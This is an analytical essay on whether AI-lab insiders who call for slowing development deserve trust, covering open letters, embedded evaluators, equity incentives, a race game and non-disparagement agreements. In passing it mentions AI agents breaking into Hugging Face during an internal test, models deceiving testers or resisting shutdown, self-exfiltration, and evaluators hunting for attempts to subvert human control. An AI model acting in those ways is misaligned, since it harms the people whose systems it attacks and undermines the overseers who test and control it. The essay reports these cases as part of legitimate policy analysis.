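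Other criticism came from outsiders with different priorities. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, said that the focus on "hypothetical and long-term risks" distracted from regulation that people needed immediately. She was worried about Google and Microsoft dominating the market, creative workers losing their jobs, and companies exaggerating what their products could do. The two groups' concerns are compatible, since a government can investigate misleading advertising and also require safety tests before a large training run. A legislator who heard from both would therefore have been too quick to conclude that each was simply promoting its own cause.

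No major lab announced a pause in response to the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Since then, labs have built models far more capable than GPT-4 without causing a global catastrophe, so the letter is easy to remember as a false alarm.

That is somewhat unfair to the signatories. They complained of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators did not understand, and did not predict a catastrophe within six months. The break-in at Hugging Face makes their complaint look more reasonable than it did in 2023. Warnings given early enough to be useful also usually seem premature. Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who signed a later statement on AI, told Meyer that he had watched the world "ignore climate warnings 35 years ago".

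Still, there is some reason to call the letter premature. A six-month pause starting in spring 2023 would have ended nearly three years before the break-in. Researchers might have used the time to make later models safer, but the letter's supporters can't show that they would have. And any signatory who would have asked for a pause at every level of capability told listeners little about GPT-4 by signing.

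### Broader statements in 2023 and 2025

Two months after the pause letter, the leaders of the biggest labs did sign a public warning. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it with Bengio and hundreds of other academics and public figures.

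Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, kept it short because people might otherwise "object to small details". The organisers also wanted to create common knowledge, so that experts who privately worried about extinction would know how many others did, and that everyone else knew it too.

The two texts differ in content as well as signatories, so comparing them doesn't isolate what insiders' names add to a warning. The pause letter would have required labs to stop training their best models within weeks, while the statement didn't require any particular action. Meyer thought this lack of demands was a large part of the statement's appeal to Altman and Amodei, since it played up the power of their technology without limiting what they could do with it.

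The lab leaders' signatures showed that fear of extinction was not confined to people who had never built an advanced AI system, but some critics were unmoved. The linguist Emily Bender wanted attention on the "real harms" that companies were already causing, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Listeners who think the danger is science fiction may only suspect a commercial motive when a chief executive signs.

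In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute again made a demand, this time for a conditional ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and prominent figures from the political left and right. The signatories shared few political views, which made it harder to argue that they were motivated by ideology.

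Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and other critics pointed out that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work and that carrying one out would be difficult. Scott Alexander, a blogger, and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Both sides could be right, but it would be just as hard to explain how a moratorium would work if every signatory had worked at a lab.

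In a poll the organisers released alongside the statement, about two in three American adults agreed that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. The poll measured support for a policy, so it doesn't show whether respondents would trust a lab employee who recommended it more than a professor who did. It does suggest that many Americans favoured strict limits without needing to hear from an insider. Because the poll came from a group campaigning for those limits, it would be sensible to check whether other pollsters get similar results with different wording.

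### Experts without a lab job

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio show that outsiders can be experts on AI. Both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that today's AI systems depend on. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. Both signed the Statement on AI Risk and the 2025 statement.

Academics also have an advantage over lab employees because they usually own no shares in a lab and need no company's permission to give an interview. Hinton, for example, worked at Google until spring 2023, and Meyer reports that he held back from criticising any company while he was there. Leaving made him a more useful public witness, even though he lost his view of Google's unreleased models.

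If scientists like these already warn the public, a lab employee who repeats their arguments adds little. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a slowdown is warranted, and that Bengio would be three times as likely to ask for one if it were warranted than if it were not. When he asks, her estimate rises to about 43 per cent. An insider, who would be twice as likely to ask if a slowdown were warranted, then makes the same request. If the insider relies on evidence that Bengio has never seen, she can combine the two requests and reach 60 per cent, but if the insider was convinced by reading Bengio, she should stay at 43 per cent because she has already counted that evidence.

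Employees therefore add most when they talk about recent facts inside their lab. An employee may know that a particular model learned to deceive its testers last month, and how her managers reacted. Bengio is usually a better source on the general theory, such as why a system that learns to pass tests might learn to deceive the testers.

An insider's knowledge can also count against a slowdown. If an insider has good evidence that a frightening published result came from a faulty test, she can correct an academic who accepted it. Listeners who want to learn from insiders also have to be willing to hear reassuring news from them.

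### Evaluators inside the labs

Independent evaluators can provide inside information without being on a lab's payroll. Until recently, they often tested only the finished version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is inadequate. A model can do harm while its developers are still using it internally, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in, and many risks depend on how well a company monitors its models and responds to warnings.

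METR gained wider access during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 26 August, it published an investigation of how the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for such work, though labs have given it access and free use of their models.

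In September, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, and Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. One company has done more than the other to carry out its promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the details. Six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications. It can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, but they can tell readers what kind of information they removed and whether they thought the removal was justified.

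Not all of Anthropic's evaluators are so independent. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already ran a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the lab.

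OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

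These are serious investigations, but few employees work under such conditions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

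*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition, that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary programme but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

Such restrictions matter because evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. Von Arx says employees "help you find your blind spots." An evaluator who doesn't know about a troubling experiment will not ask for its results. So even an employee who never speaks in public can contribute a great deal by pointing an evaluator to the right records.

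Evaluators can also learn much more than they can pass on. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of accelerating research, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but most readers can't check the evidence themselves and have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This is still an improvement on relying on the word of someone with Anthropic shares.

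The reaction to that study suggests that even experts discount insiders. Mowshowitz was surprised that it surprised so many people, since lab employees had been warning loudly that progress was speeding up. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published its own estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Rodriguez reports that the study changed some experts' minds. Perhaps they trusted METR more than Anthropic. But METR also gave them a detailed analysis and a higher estimate, so the evidence may have persuaded them regardless of its source.

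## Whether asking for a slowdown goes against an insider's interest

If a slowdown would make Anthropic's shares fall, that is a reason to trust staff who own shares when they ask for it, even though their shares are a reason to be wary when they describe how powerful their models are. Whether the shares would fall depends on the kind of slowdown, and shares are only part of what an employee has at stake.

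### What employees stand to lose and gain

A slowdown could make an employee's equity worth less, because investors value labs for their expected growth, and she could lose her job if her lab needs fewer people. Asking for one may also lead her manager to pass her over for promotion and her colleagues to resent the suggestion that their work endangers people. But she may gain a reputation for courage, live in a safer world, and perhaps benefit from rules that favour her employer over its competitors.

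For a junior engineer, the shares matter less than they seem to. Suppose, with invented figures, that hers are worth $2 million and that a slowdown would cut their value by a fifth, or $400,000. If her signature on a letter raises the chance of a slowdown by 1 in 100,000, signing costs her $4 on average. A chief executive with $10 billion in shares would lose $2 billion, and if his public support raises the chance by 1 in 100, it costs him $20 million on average. The engineer mostly risks her standing at work, which she can lose even if no government listens.

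The risk of speaking up seems to have fallen. The Irish Times quotes Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, as saying that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme", but that September 2026 brought "a bit of a dam break". An engineer who spoke up in 2024 probably lost more goodwill than one who did so after dozens of colleagues. The rewards may also have grown. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece, calls AI alarm "a route to celebrity and political influence". But signing a letter with a thousand others rarely makes anyone famous, so the possibility of such rewards is mainly a reason to be careful with people who speak alone.

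A safety researcher has different interests from an engineer who makes models more capable. When Anthropic delayed its next model in autumn 2026, it had already moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A slowdown like that gives safety researchers more colleagues and probably more influence, while shrinking the engineer's field. The engineer's request for a slowdown should therefore surprise a listener more, even if the safety researcher knows more about the danger.

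An employee also has an interest in staying alive, but that doesn't make her less believable. A slowdown serves this interest only if the danger is real, so the interest gives her no reason to raise a false alarm.

### Amodei's September essay

Few insiders have more at stake than Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

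He had not always favoured slowing down. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so labs would have had little use for extra time. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would admit independent evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two depended on rivals and governments. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". This makes the proposal easier for a lab to accept, but it also weakens any claim that he was speaking against Anthropic's interest, because by his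 account the company could slow down without losing its position.

Three of his rivals supported him, but they too gave up little by doing so, and none offered to slow down alone. Altman agreed with him and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He had told his staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside other labs. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", although Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his company had raised $20 billion to speed up its own development. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step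 Plan*. Keeping capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test.

### The stock-market listings

When Amodei published the essay, investors expected Anthropic to soon launch what might be the largest share offering in history. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes speculation that Anthropic's bankers might lower the price or postpone the sale. Amodei therefore took some financial risk by publishing then, since an executive who wanted only the highest price could have waited a few months.

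Altman responded that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". This was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, since OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus also warned future shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that could resist shutdown. The warning might go against the company's interest by putting off buyers, but it also gives the company some legal protection. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told Hindustan Times that once regulators sign off on a company's disclosures, its liability for securities fraud is limited if disaster strikes. The warning is therefore weaker evidence than the same words would be in an essay that no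 law required.

*Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Its shareholders now have a lot to lose from a slowdown. The company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. It cannot cancel about 80 per cent of that, so it would owe roughly $414 billion even if a slowdown stopped its revenue from growing.

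A slowdown need not stop a lab's revenue. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could make labs devote some of their computing power to paying customers and some to safety research, leaving less for building stronger models. Shareholders would mind this much less than an order to switch the computers off. So an insider who asks for "a slowdown" without saying what kind is not clearly asking for something against her interest.

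### Danger as advertising

Many people suspect that frightening talk about AI is a way to sell it, because a model that could take over the internet could presumably also do useful work for a company. In May 2025, David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had a habit of announcing "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were worth worrying about, but thought the company was exaggerating them for a reason. The business site Quartz likewise wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 read partly as "a positioning statement".

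The Blaze also cites GPT-2, a language model that now looks primitive. OpenAI withheld the full version in 2019, when Amodei was its research director. This is a fair example of a lab drawing attention to a model by treating it as dangerous. But OpenAI's stated worries were fake news, impersonation and spam, so the case doesn't work well as an example of a failed prediction of doom.

Some readers trust Amodei. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, by saanyaojha, considers the cynical explanation and rejects it, describing him as a man who feels obliged to say what he thinks is coming. A stronger reason to reject it is that Amodei asks for the government to have the power to take his product off the market. An advertiser might boast that his product is dangerously powerful, but he would not normally ask for that.

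Amodei might ask for a slowdown he didn't want if he expected the government to refuse. President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, and anyone who foresaw this could ask for one at little risk. Amodei made a more serious request on 30 November, when he published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then, according to the Greek news report *Anthropic* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), Democrats were due to take over Congress in January. Trump could still veto a bill, but a company that privately dreaded regulation would have had more reason to keep quiet than in September.

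Investors did not seem alarmed by Amodei's essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading that day, to $98.85, against an offering price of $83. If shareholders had expected the essay to lead to a costly slowdown, the price should have fallen. But Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it had bought from other companies, which was good news for the business. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday dropped. We can't tell from a single day's price how much each piece of news affected Anthropic's shares. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not think Amodei was about to do the company serious harm.

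The suspicion is less plausible for ordinary employees. An engineer who says that her lab's safety tests are failing is probably not helping it win customers, and another frightening quotation in the news would hardly affect her pay.

### Rules that protect the companies they restrain

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules for their industry to their own advantage. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, he compared the federal oversight that Amodei wanted to a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China caught up.

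*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, applies the charge to the September essay. It argues that large companies can afford heavy regulation and new ones can't, so Amodei's plan would leave a cartel of established labs. It also questions the independence of METR, one of the evaluators he favours. METR takes no money from AI companies, but the article points out that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

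According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for*, the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt, so this version of the law could not drive it out of business.

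Thresholds don't help a well-funded challenger, though, because a company trying to overtake Anthropic has to cross them. A limit on the pace of progress would make overtaking harder. Restrictions could also hurt developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a regulator cannot recall the copies. Wilcox argues that these models threaten Anthropic's business, which depends on charging for access to closed ones.

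The best evidence for the critics is a draft bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices and that the press obtained in autumn 2026. It would have overridden significant parts of state AI law in exchange for federal rules under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a court to block a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) calls this a bad trade. He quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as replying that the company wanted states to keep an important role and would revise the text.

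By 30 November, Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports with approval that Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for negligence even if they had obeyed every AI regulation. A company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for a rule that lets people sue it. The change may show that he had been sincere from the start, or that exposure had forced the company to ask for more. Either way, legislators would do well to judge Anthropic by the bills it drafts as well as by its chief executive's essays.

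Companies on the other side have interests too. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models. It had 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI later did, even though it mostly sells closed models, so a company's business does not perfectly predict its position. But a listener who discounts Anthropic's argument because it suits Anthropic should discount Nvidia's for the same reason.

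A law can be good even if it helps the company that proposed it. The possibility of regulatory capture is a reason to doubt that Amodei is speaking against his interest, which removes one reason to believe him, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. It also applies poorly to the engineer with $2 million in shares. Even if a slowdown would raise the value of her shares by a fifth instead of lowering it, her signature would earn her an average of four dollars.

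### Why not quit?

A third objection is that anyone who believed the warnings would stop building the technology. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes someone who thinks AI could destroy the world within three years and sees people who agree still building it at full speed. He says that person would naturally wonder whether the builders belong to a death cult.

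Buterin was replying to Scott Alexander, who had coined SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters want worried employees to quit regardless of their role, and worried companies to stop even if their rivals continue. Alexander prefers a global pause but doubts governments will agree to one. If they don't, he thinks the outcome will depend on whether the most careful companies have a lead and enough staff who understand the danger. Persuading those people to leave would weaken this fallback plan.

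Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He says resignations obviously help raise the alarm, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. He concedes that a slowdown by everyone is probably not coming and that it makes sense to prepare for not getting one.

Critics and defenders of insiders who stay disagree partly about ethics and partly about what happens after a resignation. If an engineer who makes models more capable leaves, her lab may slow down slightly or replace her. If a safety researcher leaves, the lab may go just as fast with less care. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore stronger against the engineer, and it would be unreasonable to apply it to every insider who stays. Insiders who stay can also appeal to the prisoner's dilemma that the labs face.

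### A race between two labs

Suppose there are only two labs, and each must either slow down or race. The numbers are how much each lab values each outcome, counting both safety and profit.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Lab A does better by racing whether Lab B slows (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for Lab B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

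A promise to slow down won't fix this, because each lab does better by breaking it, but a law that fines any lab for racing can. Lab A's payoff from racing is then 4 minus the fine if Lab B slows and 2 minus the fine if Lab B races, so a fine of more than 1 makes slowing the better choice in both cases. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine has to be more than 4. This is one reason Amodei calls evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

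An employee of Lab A can therefore help it race today and ask Congress to restrain both labs tomorrow without contradicting herself. She thinks that both labs slowing (3) is better than both racing (2), and that slowing alone would leave her lab with 1. Resigning would not bring about the outcome worth 3 unless so many colleagues followed that the lab had to slow, or the publicity helped to pass a law.

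### What the game leaves open

Either fear or greed could lead an executive to ask for a law that binds everybody, so a consistent position does not prove sincerity. An executive who cares only about money could value the four outcomes in the same way, because two companies often earn more if they agree to compete less. Ordinary cartels work this way, which is why The American Conservative can call a plan a cartel when its supporters regard it as a safety measure.

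The numbers could also be wrong. Suppose that two racing labs are so likely to cause a disaster that each gets 0, with the other figures unchanged. If Lab B races, Lab A now gets 1 by slowing and 0 by racing, so it should slow down even alone. This assumes that a second racer adds much more danger, since Lab A would also suffer from a disaster that Lab B caused alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei believes that a careful company at the front improves its rivals' behaviour, which would be a reason not to slow down alone.

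Or suppose that winning the race is itself dangerous, so that racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4. Each lab then prefers to slow as long as it is confident that the other will. Inspections might then be enough without fines, and a lab that refused to slow after its rivals had verifiably done so would need to justify its refusal.

The table also leaves out everyone who doesn't work for or invest in a lab. They share the danger but not most of the profits, so a choice that is rational for Lab A may still be wrong.

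The race is only part of Amodei's own defence. In his November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but also because the benefits are great and he thinks AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. Someone who keeps building only because of his rivals should say yes. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out.

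### Tests a listener can apply

Because nobody can read an insider's mind, a useful test is whether her request would bind her own employer. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to help build the next one. That would bind Anthropic, as would a government power to halt training. He may be right to support keeping advanced chips from China, but that position counts for less on this test because the restriction falls mainly on Anthropic's competitors and he isn't asking his own company to give anything up.

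Another test is whether the speaker gives something up by making the request or by acting to support it. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also began waiting 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve its successors. Häggström calculates that if only six more generations of models separate us from losing control, those waits would add up to 84 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents such measures as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them if they become too expensive. Still, Anthropic did delay training, although the two-lab game predicts no delay.

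Anthropic's longer record is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft bill. Amodei listed decisions that had hurt the business, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin listed signs of racing, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow or stop alone if it could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions came at a substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. A listener can reasonably give Amodei credit for these decisions while doubting that he would make one that meant losing the lead.

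Whether a junior employee is acting against her interest depends on what she personally risks. Someone who criticises her managers by name risks more than someone who repeats what her chief executive recently said. Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July letter, so an OpenAI engineer who signed it probably had little to fear from him.

The last test is whether anyone can check the claim, which matters most when the speaker's motives are unclear. In response to Jacob Coxon's warning, The Blaze asks which decisions endangered people, what evidence establishes the danger and which safeguards would address it. These are good questions to ask any insider. An evaluator can use company records to confirm a claim such as "We released this model before finishing that test", which is then worth believing even if the speaker wanted attention or owned shares in a rival. Hubinger's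 estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is much harder to check, so a listener has to rely more on his judgement and honesty.

Amodei's fear of an internet-wide botnet lies somewhere in between. His timeframe was 6 to 12 months from September 2026, so people will know by autumn 2027 whether one has appeared. But he said only that a swarm could become capable of this, and if labs slow down or improve their safeguards in the meantime, the absence of a botnet won't show that he was wrong.

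## What employees are free to say

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, can publish an essay about the company without anyone's permission. An engineer there or at a rival lab may have signed a contract that restricts what she can reveal, and her managers can usually decide whether she talks to journalists. Listeners need to know about these limits because an insider's silence is reassuring only if she was free to speak.

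### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to choose between keeping their equity and keeping the right to criticise the company. Technology workers often get most of their pay as equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, over time. Willison quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, on the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. It included a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade them to tell people that it existed.

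The company also set deadlines for signing. The blogger Hasnain quotes a termination letter, obtained by Vox, that gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units. Gizmodo reports that some had only a week. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

These terms greatly raised what a former employee risked by speaking. The hypothetical engineer with $2 million in shares would lose four dollars on average by signing a letter, but she could have lost the whole $2 million over one critical sentence if she had left OpenAI under the old agreement.

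Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left without signing the company's non-disparagement agreement. This was a costly signal, because he risked equity that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts at nearly $2 million.

The day after Vox published its first article, Sam Altman apologised. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

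Vox then obtained company documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed the termination letter with the 60-day deadline, and Altman had reportedly signed some of the documents that allowed the company to take equity back. The signatures show that the threat was part of the company's official paperwork, not something an overzealous manager made up. They don't prove that Altman knew about it, because executives sign many papers they haven't read closely.

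Futurism quotes OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. This may well be true, but OpenAI would have had no need to cancel anyone's equity if the threat of losing it was enough to make people sign.

OpenAI also told former employees that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement obligations, according to Best of AI's summary of Vox's reporting. Some have since criticised the company publicly. In April 2025, twelve former employees accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots and asked a federal judge to let them contribute to Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, Fortune (2025) reports. A year earlier, any of them who had signed the exit agreement would have risked their equity by doing this.

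In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous models, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It also promised not to make anyone conceal the existence of such a term. These promises are useful, but a company can change its own policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

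### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the first Vox article, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that as long as governments did not oversee the labs effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable. Yet confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise their concerns only with the companies themselves, which might be the ones failing to act. They asked the labs to commit to four principles:

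1. A lab will not forbid criticism of the company over risks, and will not punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
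4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, because companies normally treat leaking as grounds for dismissal. The signatories limited it by accepting that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public. None of the principles would require a lab to slow development.

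Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Among those who gave their names, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working at a lab. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter from outside.

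It is telling that none of the four employees would sign their name to a request for the freedom to speak, even after Altman had apologised, though four people are too small a sample to show much about OpenAI's workforce. Their anonymity also made them less useful as witnesses, because readers couldn't find out whether they worked on safety, sales or something else.

Some readers wanted more detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer acknowledges that the signatories had said the agreements they signed prevented them from saying more. But someone with nothing alarming to reveal could give the same explanation.

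It is still a plausible explanation, because non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements restrict different things. A non-disparagement agreement stops a former employee from calling her lab reckless, while a confidentiality agreement only stops her from publishing the test results that made her think so. OpenAI's changes in 2024 mostly removed restrictions on criticism. Labs have legitimate reasons to keep confidentiality agreements, since some of what they protect could help competitors or criminals.

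An employee who wants a slowdown may therefore be free to state her conclusion but not her evidence, even though listeners most need her to share recent facts from inside the lab.

### Permission to talk to the media

An employee whose contract allows her to criticise her employer may still hold back because of her managers. Nanda described how this works in a September 2025 online debate about whether lab safety researchers should publicly support a halt to AI development.

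He thought a large company usually lets employees appear on podcasts or speak to journalists on the record only if it trusts them to be careful. These employees can hold alarming opinions, but they have to avoid giving a journalist an easy headline about a safety researcher turning on his own company. Someone who causes trouble will probably lose permission for future appearances. Podcast hosts have a reason to cooperate because they want to interview other people from the same lab. The company's communications staff also often insist on a right to edit the recording.

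Employees also adjust their vocabulary. Nanda's example was saying "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center", which means the same to a specialist but makes a duller headline. He said he and his colleagues could still say a fair amount about the dangers being real, and that in interviews he tried to say only true things and avoid topics where he couldn't say anything worthwhile.

He did not think one frank remark would get anyone fired, but he could imagine someone being fired for repeatedly going on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to express inflammatory views. He worried more about senior managers coming to see safety researchers as troublemakers and listening to them less, which he believed had already happened to some extent.

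Nanda saw all this as normal corporate behaviour and no sign of a plot to hide the risks of AI. The people who approve interviews are employed to protect the company's image, not to decide whether a particular warning matters to the world. He advised audiences to assume that anyone who represents a large company in public "will not be fully speaking their mind". He regretted that viewers of his own interviews might draw wrong conclusions from them.

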